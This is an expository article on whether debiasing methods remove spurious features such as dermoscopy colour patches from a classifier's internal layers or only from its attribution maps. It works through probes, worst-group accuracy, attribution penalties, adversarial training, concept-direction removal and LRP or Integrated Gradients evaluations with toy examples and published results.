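# Whether Debiasing Removes Spurious Features from a Network's Layers or Only from Its Attribution Maps

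## What it means for a spurious feature to be removed

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but neither causes the label nor forms part of its meaning. Neural networks that classify images or text often learn to rely on such features because doing so raises accuracy wherever the correlation holds. Debiasing methods try to stop this reliance by changing a network's training, weights or outputs. Researchers check the result with several kinds of evidence, which can disagree. For example, an attribution map, which is meant to show which pixels mattered, may look right after debiasing even though the inner layers still encode the feature and the decision still depends on it.

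A much-studied case comes from skin-cancer diagnosis. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Elliptical coloured patches, which they identify as colour calibration charts, appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones, although a patch has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on images from the archive, then pasted patches into malignant test images, excluding those where the patch covered part of the lesion. The classifier labelled as benign 69.5% of the malignant images that it had diagnosed correctly before the patch was added.

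### Layers, maps, masks and probes

The classifier in that study, VGG16, is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer produces are called activations, and together they form an intermediate representation of the image. A unit is one neuron or one channel of a layer, where a channel is the grid of activations produced by applying the same small filter at every position. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, which apply such filters, followed by three fully connected layers, whose neurons each take a weighted sum of all the previous layer's activations. The last layer, the final classifier, produces a score for each class. A fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities, and a threshold on the probability of malignancy determines the diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues set this threshold at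 0.4 to catch more cancers.

Training does not require a unit to match something a person could name. For example, one unit may be active only on patches, and another on both patches and lesion borders.

An attribution map gives each input pixel a score that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability of "benign". It usually appears as a heatmap over the image. Some methods work backwards from the output through the layers, while others cover part of the image and record how the output changes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) surveys both kinds.

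A spurious feature that occupies a definite region of the image, such as a coloured patch, is an artifact, and an artifact mask is a binary map of its pixels. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) publish such masks for the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection, with the value 255 at artifact pixels and 0 elsewhere. They found darkened image borders in 9,187 cases, ruler marks in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621, so skin images contain other possible shortcuts besides the coloured patch. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) generated masks for the patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and keeping those whose average colour was far from a typical skin tone. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks but widened them after finding that some did not cover the whole patch. Such errors in a mask affect any measurement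 that relies on it.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations of a frozen layer. To build one for patches, a researcher runs images with and without patches through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. If the probe correctly predicts whether new images contain patches, the patch is decodable from that layer. The probe's weights also define a direction in the layer's activation space, called a concept direction or concept activation vector, along which images with patches differ from images without them.

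### Four meanings of "the bias is gone"

Someone who reports that debiasing has removed the patch from a skin-lesion classifier may mean any of the following:

- The attribution map no longer marks the patch.
- The output no longer changes with the patch: adding or deleting one, with all else held fixed, leaves the predicted probability where it was.
- No probe can decode the patch from a given layer.
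- No unit in the network responds to the patch.

A classifier affects a patient only through its output. It uses a feature if changing that feature, with all else fixed, changes the output. A classifier that does not use the calibration patch will not miss a melanoma because a patch lies beside it. A probe cannot show whether the classifier uses the patch, because it only measures whether activations and patches are associated. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) makes this point using the causal hierarchy, which separates associations in observed data from the effects of deliberate changes. Those effects generally cannot be determined from associations alone.

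A feature can be decodable without being used. Suppose a small network's final classifier receives two activations, *a* from a unit that is active on irregular lesion borders and *b* from a unit that is active on patches, and computes a malignancy score of 2*a* − 3*b*. Debiasing sets the weight on *b* to zero, so the score no longer depends on patches. The patch unit is as active as before, and a probe on this layer still decodes the patch without error. This remaining information matters if another team refits the final classifier on data with the same correlation, because the weight on *b* can then return.

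Debiasing can also clean up an attribution map while leaving some of the network's layers unchanged. Rieger and colleagues took a VGG16 network pretrained on everyday photographs, froze its early layers and trained only the fully connected ones, with a penalty on the importance of the patch region. The resulting heatmaps showed less importance on the patches. But the frozen layers did not change, so a probe on any of them would decode the patch exactly as well in the penalised network as in one trained without the penalty.

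The attribution map can also be clean while the output still depends on the patch. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes units that encode an absence, meaning that the presence of a feature lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a patch-detecting unit and some other source of positive input. If the malignancy score works this way, it is high partly because there is no patch in the image. The map for a malignant lesion without a patch would then look clean because there are no patch pixels to mark, but adding a patch would lower the score. The paper therefore also computes the map for a class on images from other classes. Here, that means mapping the malignancy score on benign images that contain patches.

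Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated networks so that the attribution maps became arbitrary while the predictions stayed the same. They conclude that penalising explanations does not guarantee correcting what the model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that better-looking maps and reduced reliance on a shortcut did not always occur together in controlled tests, one of which used a coloured square.

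A layer can encode a feature that no single unit clearly detects, so inspecting units one by one can miss a feature that a probe finds easily. In a layer of 100 units, for example, a patch might raise each activation by only a fifth of a standard deviation, with independent, normally distributed noise in every unit. Given equal numbers of images with and without patches, the best guess from a single unit is right about 54% of the time. A probe that adds up all 100 activations is right about 84% of the time, because the small shifts accumulate faster than the noise.

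A probe can overstate or understate how much a layer encodes about the patch. Since patches in ISIC occur only beside benign lesions, a probe can predict patches better than chance from a layer that encodes only how benign a lesion looks. A linear probe may also fail on a layer that encodes the patch in a more complicated form, which later layers can still use. The output is certain not to depend on the patch only if no classifier could recover the patch from a layer and every path from the input to the output runs through that layer.

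### Test data, groups and worst-group accuracy

ISIC is one of four datasets that recur in this research. Its patches are valuable because nobody planned the correlation between them and benign lesions, and because a mask can isolate them. But the archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so researchers have to create these examples by pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background.

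CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for attributes such as hair colour and gender. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses it to predict gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature. The training images are mostly of blonde women and non-blonde men, while the test images show non-blonde women and blonde men. This is an inverted test set, in which the spurious feature is paired with the opposite class to the one in training. Other studies instead predict hair colour with gender as the spurious feature, which masking cannot remove from a face.

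In natural-language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In common training sets, the implication holds more often when the sentences share many words, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. Overlap is a relation between the two sentences, so a mask cannot remove it by covering a single word.

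Researchers measure reliance in any of these by dividing the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The counts below come from *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
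| ISIC | malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant, pasted patch | 0 | 821 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. It can be low even when average accuracy is high. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network (a common image classifier) on ISIC that reached 84% accuracy on average but only 37% on malignant lesions with a pasted patch. The average stayed high because benign images outnumber malignant ones in the test set by more than three to one.

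The figure reflects both reliance on the spurious feature and the difficulty of the task, because the same network correctly classified only 57% of malignant lesions that had no patch. It also depends on how researchers define the groups. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) follows an older convention for ISIC with three groups (benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant). Worst-group accuracy over those three does not cover malignant lesions beside a patch, the dangerous case, so worst-group accuracies on ISIC are not always comparable between papers.

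### Where debiasing methods act

The main families of debiasing method differ in the part of the system that they alter:

- Output-threshold methods leave the network as it is and move the cut-off at which a probability becomes a decision, sometimes separately for each group.
- Last-layer retraining refits the final classifier on data with equal numbers from each group, while all earlier layers stay frozen.
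- An attribution penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows as more attribution falls inside the artifact mask.
- Fine-tuning against an adversary attaches a second classifier that learns to predict the spurious feature from an intermediate representation, and trains the network to make that prediction fail.
- Concept-direction methods estimate the direction that stands for the feature in one layer and suppress the activations along it.
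- Pruning deletes units or connections that appear to carry the feature.

Moving a threshold or refitting the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a patch remains just as decodable from them. The other four methods can in principle make it less decodable, depending on which layers they alter.

Another approach is to change the training images. Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches with computer-generated skin and retrained the classifier on the edited images. One of the methods Anders and colleagues propose instead adds the artifact to images of every class, so that its presence no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

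## What each debiasing method puts pressure on: theory and small models

Each debiasing method acts on a particular quantity, such as a threshold, a set of weights, a slope or the error of a second classifier. Once we know which quantity a method's objective constrains, we can also see what it leaves free. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a layer with two units.

Suppose units *a* and *b* feed the final classifier of a simplified skin-lesion network. Unit *a* carries the core feature and is +1 for a benign lesion and −1 for a malignant one. Unit *b* carries the artifact and is +1 if the image contains a coloured patch and −1 if not. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the two activations and predicts "benign" if the sum is above zero. Debiasing changes the weights on *a* and *b* from (1, 3) to (1, 0).

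| Image | *a* | *b* | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign, patch | +1 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| benign, no patch | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| malignant, patch | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| malignant, no patch | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

The network misclassifies both kinds of image in the middle rows with the original weights, but classifies all four kinds correctly with the new ones. The patch stays decodable, as in the earlier example with two activations, because the sign of *b* identifies it without error under either set of weights.

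### Thresholds and last-layer retraining

Changing the threshold leaves the network's weights unchanged. In the original network, a malignant lesion with a patch scores higher than a benign lesion without one, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. Using a threshold of 3 for images with a patch and −3 for images without one solves this, because the rule *a* + 3*b* > 3*b* reduces to *a* > 0. The decision then ignores the patch, although the score still changes by 6 when a patch appears. The system needs to know which images contain patches, and anything else that uses the raw score inherits the bias.

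Last-layer retraining replaces the weights (1, 3) directly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the network as an encoder that turns an image *x* into a vector *z* = *f*_enc(*x*) and a final layer *f*_cls that turns *z* into class scores. Retraining fits a new *f*_cls by logistic regression and sends no gradient to the encoder, so every image produces the same *z* as before.

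Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, who invented the method, regard this as a strength. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), they argue that the network's features are good enough and that the fault lies in how the last layer weights them. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they placed the same birds on a plain grey background, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. On the standard Waterbirds data, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

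A small theoretical model explains why the weight on a spurious feature grows in training and why balanced data bring it down. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, consider a network that gives weight *c* to a core feature and *s* to a spurious one, where the two agree in a fraction *r* of the examples. Its average loss is

L = −*r* log σ(*c* + *s*) − (1 − *r*) log σ(*c* − *s*), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

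The first term covers examples where both features point to the right class, and the second covers those where the spurious feature points to the wrong one. If training stops while *c* is 1 and the features agree in 98% of examples, the loss is lowest at *s* = 3, which gives the original weights of the two-unit network. Learning the core feature better lowers the best *s* only partly, to about 2.1 when *c* = 3. On balanced data, where *r* is 0.5, the loss is the same for *s* and −*s* and is lowest at *s* = 0. Refitting the last layer on such data therefore produces weights of the form (1, 0).

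Qiu and colleagues observed the same pattern in trained networks with 100 hidden units. The inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one task the core feature, which determined the label, was the product of ten entries. The spurious feature was the product of four others, which is easier to learn. The hidden units split into a group that tracked the spurious feature and a group that tracked the core one. When the two features agreed in 90% of examples, the spurious group persisted after the network had learned the core feature. When they agreed in about 60%, the spurious feature gradually faded. Qiu and colleagues attribute the success of last-layer retraining to smaller weights on the spurious group, as happens to *b* in the two-unit example. Their theory assumes that the two groups are separate, and they acknowledge that real features may overlap.

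Retraining the last layer cannot recover a core feature that earlier layers have discarded. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) tested untrained networks of three to five layers on coloured digits. Colour and digit identity both became harder to decode with depth, but digit identity, the core feature, declined faster. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) address this kind of loss by fitting the new classifier on selected features from all layers. This improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks, but it also reweights existing features. Both retraining methods need balanced data, which the ISIC archive alone cannot supply.

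### The attribution penalty

An attribution penalty can reach every trainable layer. The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here yₙₖ is 1 if image *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. The artifact mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel *j* of image *n* belongs to the artifact. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The middle term is the penalty, which squares the slope of the log probabilities with respect to each artifact pixel and sums the results. The last term discourages large weights θ. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

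In the two-unit network, a patch pixel affects the score only through *b*, so the slope of the score with respect to that pixel is the weight on *b* multiplied by the slope of *b*. If the weight on *b* goes to zero, the patch remains as decodable as before, but if *b* stops responding to the pixel, the patch starts to disappear from the layer. The penalty is equally small in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which happened. A second patch unit with an opposite weight could also cancel the slope while both units stayed active.

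The penalty also constrains slopes rather than the effect of adding a whole patch. Suppose *b* stays at −1 until a patch reaches 40% of full colour intensity, climbs to +1 by 60%, and then stays flat. At full intensity the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero too, even with a weight of 3 on *b*. Yet adding the patch raises the score by 6. This dependence could raise the penalty only if some training images contained patches between 40% and 60% intensity, where *b* changes.

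The penalty applies only to images with a patch, because the mask is empty for the others. In ISIC, every patch lies beside a benign lesion, so the penalty never measures a slope on a malignant lesion with a patch. The penalty also misses some effects because it sums over classes. For two classes with predicted probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the penalised slope equals (1 − 2*p*) times the slope of the score, so it is zero at *p* = 0.5, however strongly the pixel affects the score.

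The penalty can still work in practice. Ross and colleagues built five-by-five-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and one on the top row. Without the penalty, networks consistently learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, they switched to the top-row rule once about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, were annotated. Fifty annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used both rules.

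*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a penalty on input gradients removed a spurious feature from input-gradient maps but not from two other kinds of attribution map. The images were handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade matched the digit in training. The penalty raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without squares. The square's share of attribution fell from 23.1% to 0.0% according to input gradients, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% according to GradCAM, which builds a map from a late layer, and from 59.8% to 32.1% according to LIME, which hides parts of the image. The recovered accuracy is good evidence that the network stopped using the square, while the drop to 0.0% is much weaker evidence because training minimised that number directly.

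### Fine-tuning against an adversary

Adversarial training targets the layer's content. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the standard version. An encoder *h* turns an input *x* into a vector, a classifier *c* predicts the label *y* from it, and an adversary *adv* predicts the unwanted feature *z*. With *L* as the cross-entropy loss, training solves two problems together:

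- The adversary minimises *L*(*adv*(*h*(*x*)), *z*).
- The encoder and classifier minimise *L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − *L*(*adv*(*h*(*x*)), *z*).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so one training step improves the adversary while changing the encoder to make the adversary's task harder.

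This objective constrains only what the adversary can extract. Suppose two units *u* and *v* are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the image contains a patch exactly when the two match. Flipping both signs leaves the patch label unchanged, so any weight that shifts a linear adversary's prediction the right way on one image shifts it equally the wrong way on another. The best weights under cross-entropy are therefore zero, and the adversary performs at chance. But two rectified units in a later layer can compute |*u* + *v*|, which is 2 with a patch and 0 without, so the network can still use the patch.

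A more powerful adversary prevents the encoder from hiding information that way, but it may still miss information that its own architecture can extract. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary with one hidden layer was trained to predict the author's race. They estimated race automatically, based partly on dialect, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0% on that data and 59.7% on new tweets.

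The gap arises because the encoder's gradient passes through the adversary's current weights, so the encoder learns to defeat those weights. A new classifier trains on a fixed encoder and can find another way to recover the same information. Adversarial training still reduced leakage, since a classifier trained on the ordinary encoder had reached 64.5%. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) argues theoretically that, under certain conditions, its version of adversarial training converges without leaking the protected attribute. It also reports better protection than earlier methods on eight datasets. The guarantee holds only under those conditions, so it is still necessary to train a new classifier after debiasing to test for leakage.

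Adversarial training can also fail to remove an unwanted feature when that feature is correlated with the label. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) give the example of a representation with one dimension for profession, the label, and one for gender, the unwanted feature. The encoder must compress this representation into a single number, using either profession alone or a mixture of profession and gender. Both options classify profession perfectly and hold the gender adversary to 50% accuracy. But the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training selects the encoder that still depends on gender. Kumar et al. prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers on top of a frozen representation, under specified conditions on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

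Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training without those assumptions. On natural-language inference, where negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction, it reduced reliance on negation but left a substantial amount. On two Twitter tasks it made no significant difference. When they started from a classifier that did not use the spurious feature, adversarial training introduced some reliance on it. The adversary's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the classifier used the spurious feature, because features that legitimately predict the label also predict anything correlated with the label.

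### Removing a direction or a unit

Concept-direction methods act on one direction in one layer. If *v* is a vector of length 1 along the concept direction, the simplest edit replaces each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. In the two-unit network, *v* = (0, 1) turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, 0), so later layers cannot recover the patch from this layer's activations. Earlier layers still encode the patch, and connections that bypass the edited layer may still carry it. A penalty along the direction is weaker because it only shrinks the slope of the score along *v*, which here is the weight on *b*. It can therefore reduce the network's use of the patch without making the patch less decodable.

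Both versions depend on finding the right direction. A probe trained on correlated data tends to produce a direction that mixes the artifact with the core feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the unwanted feature alone would give the probe perfect accuracy. Suppose the probe returns *v* = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing *v* changes the first unit from *a* to 0.64*a* − 0.48*b*. This makes a final classifier with weights (1, 0) depend on the patch, which it did not use before.

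Their experiments produced this kind of damage in a classifier trained to detect number words without using sentence length. They repeatedly removed directions that a probe associated with length. In one setting, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh removal step, which is a natural point to stop. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. After enough further steps, the classifier's accuracy on its original task fell to chance.

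Removing an artifact's direction can also remove much of a core feature that lies close to it, even if the direction is estimated perfectly. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri derive a simple bound in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (preprint, September 2026). Let *u* and *v* be unit vectors along the core feature and the artifact, with cosine ρ between them. Subtracting everything along *v* leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the length of *u*, or 44% at ρ = 0.9.

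A different linear map *P* can preserve the core direction exactly while removing the artifact, so that *Pu* = *u* and *Pv* = 0, but it can amplify noise. The core direction is *u* = ρ*v* + √(1 − ρ²)*s*, where *s* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *v*. Applying *P* to both sides gives *u* = √(1 − ρ²)*Ps*, so *P* must stretch *s* by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Any noise along *s* grows by the same factor, which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. If the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no linear map can keep one and remove the other. This limit applies only to linear edits, and a nonlinear layer may still be able to separate the two features.

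Pruning has the opposite weakness, in that it removes little information when many units carry it. Deleting *b* removes all information about the patch from the two-unit layer. But in the earlier example of 100 units that each carried a faint trace of the patch, deleting ten would lower the probe's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

### An autoencoder that suppresses one feature

Samanta and colleagues also tested suppression in an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) small enough to trace every contribution. The input has 16 features, each present with probability 0.1, and the hidden layer has four dimensions, so features have to share directions. The network computes the hidden layer *h* = *Ex* from the input *x*, then the reconstruction ReLU(*Uh* + bias), where *E* and *U* are weight matrices and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The experiment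 suppresses one feature, B, while keeping the other 15, including A. In the main test, A and B point in exactly opposite directions in the hidden layer.

After training the network to reconstruct all the features, the researchers added the square of B's output to the loss. They first kept the encoder *E* fixed, as last-layer retraining does, and measured how well the output still detected B using AUROC. This is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. Averages over 30 models were as follows:

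| State of the network | AUROC for detecting B |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.853 |
| After suppression, encoder fixed | 0.504 |
| Same network, B's old bias restored | 0.820 |
| After suppression, encoder also trained, B's old bias restored | 0.501 |

Restoring the old bias, a single number, recovered most of the detection. B still raised its own score before the ReLU, but suppression had pushed nearly all the scores below zero, and the ReLU turns every negative score into zero. The old bias lifted some of them back above zero. But at a threshold that gave about 1.2% false alarms, the restored output detected only 37% of inputs containing B, and its estimates of B's size remained poor.

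The network could reduce this loss and still detect B. If *t* is the true value of B and *y* the output, the terms for B are (*y* − *t*)²/16 + *y*², which are smallest when *y* = *t*/17. Dividing an output by 17 makes it small without changing which inputs score highest, so AUROC stays at 0.853. Much the same happened in a variant with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, where suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but lowered AUROC only from 0.853 to 0.851.

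When the researchers trained the encoder as well, the length of B's contribution to the hidden layer shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023. A linear probe's AUROC on that layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The AUROC of a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, fell only from 0.931 before suppression to 0.722. Adding a little noise to the hidden layer lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.502, so the remaining signal was weak.

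Most of this weakening came from training the other 15 outputs, not from the penalty on B. Training only those outputs, with no loss on B's output, shrank B's contribution to 0.0025. In the same training with B absent from every input, B's contribution stayed at 0.2000. B was statistically independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared hidden layer only disturbed their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues prove that such interference raises the loss under simplified conditions, and training then reduces it.

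A spurious feature differs here because it is correlated with the label. Their proof does not cover correlated features, and they note that training can reward keeping part of such a feature. In a skin-lesion network trained on biased data, the classification loss may therefore preserve the patch in the layers where this autoencoder lost B. The experiment also suppressed an output rather than debiasing a classifier, so its results may not apply to debiasing.

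Experiments on small models can prove that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs in large networks. Here the researchers knew every feature in advance and placed A and B in opposite directions. When they let 30 networks learn their own encoders, suppression with the encoder fixed lowered AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.658. With one extra trainable layer before the output, AUROC after restoring the bias was only 0.538. A large image classifier has many such layers, and nobody has a complete list of its features or knows in advance which units carry a patch.

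## Evidence from attribution maps

Researchers can compute an attribution map for a large classifier without knowing which units encode an artifact. They often check debiasing by comparing maps from before and after it to see whether the scores in the artifact's region have fallen. The strength of this evidence depends on how the attribution method assigns scores and what scores it produces for networks whose reliance on an artifact is already known.

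### Two ways to compute a map

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which compares an image *x* with a baseline image *x*′, usually an all-black one. The method has three steps:

1. Build a series of images that fade in from the baseline to *x*. Between 20 and 300 images are enough.
2. For each image, compute the slope of the network's output *F* with respect to every pixel.
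3. Average the slopes for each pixel, then multiply by the difference between the pixel's values in *x* and *x*′.

As a formula, the score of pixel *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The scores of all the pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Averaging along the series also catches effects that the slope at *x* alone would miss. In the earlier example of a patch unit that switches only between 40% and 60% of full colour intensity, the slope is zero for a fully coloured patch. But the series includes the range where the unit switches, so the patch pixels together score 6, the full effect of adding the patch. A pixel that is black in *x* equals the baseline and scores zero, however the network uses it. The network could therefore use the darkened borders in many ISIC images as a shortcut, and these maps would barely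 show it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score before the network converts it into a probability. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes, LRP redistributes this score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The total stays constant from layer to layer. Under the basic rule, each unit *j* divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

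*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σ_q *a*_q*w*_qⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j*. A common variant, LRP-ε, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, because contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce huge relevances. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses an ε of 0.001.

In the two-unit skin-lesion network with weights (1, 3), a malignant lesion with a patch has *a* = −1 and *b* = +1, so its score for "benign" is 2. Unit *a* receives a relevance of −1 and unit *b* receives +3, which it passes back to the patch pixels. After debiasing changes the weights to (1, 0), *b* receives no relevance and the patch disappears from the map. The map correctly shows that the score no longer depends on *b*, although the patch is still decodable.

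In ReLU networks, basic LRP comes close to multiplying each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains. Zero then acts as an implicit baseline, and for the same slope a bright pixel scores higher than a dark one. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every image. An LRP map may therefore change after fine-tuning just because the weights were rearranged, even if the network's outputs stay the same.

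### Scoring a map against a region

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, define several scores for a rectangle drawn around an artifact:

- The relevance fraction is the sum of the relevance inside the rectangle divided by the sum over the whole image.
- The average drop is the relevance before debiasing minus the relevance after it, averaged over the pixels in the rectangle.
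- The share of pixels that drop is the fraction of pixels in the rectangle whose relevance is lower after debiasing.

Suppose a rectangle contains four pixels with relevances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the relevances in the whole image sum to 20. After debiasing, the four relevances are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the total for the image is still 20. The relevance fraction has fallen from 50% to 25%, the average drop per pixel is 1.25, and relevance has dropped in 75% of the pixels. A further test compares the mean relevance in the rectangle before and after debiasing across many images. It returns 1 if a t-test finds a drop with p < 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't measure the size of the drop.

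The average drop and the share of pixels whose relevance drops can both be high when nothing important has changed. Halving every weight in a final classifier with no bias term and a threshold of zero halves the class score but leaves every decision the same. LRP relevances add up to the class score, so they halve too. In the example, the average drop would again be 1.25 and the relevance of all four pixels would drop, but the relevance fraction would stay at 50%. Normalising the maps first avoids this problem.

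Negative relevance can also make successful debiasing look like a failure. If an artifact counts against a class, its pixels may have a relevance of −4 for that class. A debiasing method that brings this relevance to zero has succeeded, but the average drop in relevance is −4. Sztukiewicz and colleagues do not specify whether their scores keep the signs.

### Neckties and smiles

Sztukiewicz and colleagues used these scores to test whether debiasing moves relevance away from an artifact, in this case a necktie. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 to detect smiles in CelebA portraits. They set the correlation between neckties and smiling at several levels by leaving out some images. They debiased each network on separate images with the same correlation, then tested it on images in which neckties and smiling were uncorrelated.

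The EqualizedOdds metric measured bias in the output by comparing people with and without neckties. It calculates the gap between the two groups in the share of smiling faces classified as smiling, does the same for faces that are not smiling, and reports the larger gap. Zero means equal treatment on this measure. The gap widened for all methods as the correlation grew, but most of the five debiasing methods made it smaller than in the original network.

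The LRP maps, which the researchers averaged over 128 images, showed considerable relevance on the necktie before debiasing. For smiling people with neckties the relevance was strongly negative, which suggests that the network counted the necktie as evidence against a smile. The debiasing methods changed the maps as follows:

- Threshold optimisation left the maps unchanged.
- Two forms of adversarial fine-tuning reduced relevance on the necktie. The reductions looked modest in the averaged maps but were clear in most of the region scores. One of the two, which the paper calls ZhangAL, also achieved the best EqualizedOdds, a quantity it optimises directly.
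- Two concept-direction methods, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, produced the most visible shifts. RR-ClArC almost eliminated relevance from the necktie region in three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. Both methods lowered accuracy.

Results were broadly similar with Integrated Gradients and with a second artifact, hats. The concept-direction methods also improved EqualizedOdds without optimising any measure of fairness. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that moving relevance away from an artifact and making the output fairer are related in both directions.

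Threshold optimisation does not alter the network, so its unchanged maps are a useful check on the procedure. They also show that debiasing does not always change the maps, because a new threshold can change how the system treats each group. For the other four methods, the results are reasonable evidence that debiasing changed how the score depends on pixels near the necktie. The researchers compared maps of the same images, so differences between the photographs cannot explain the shift.

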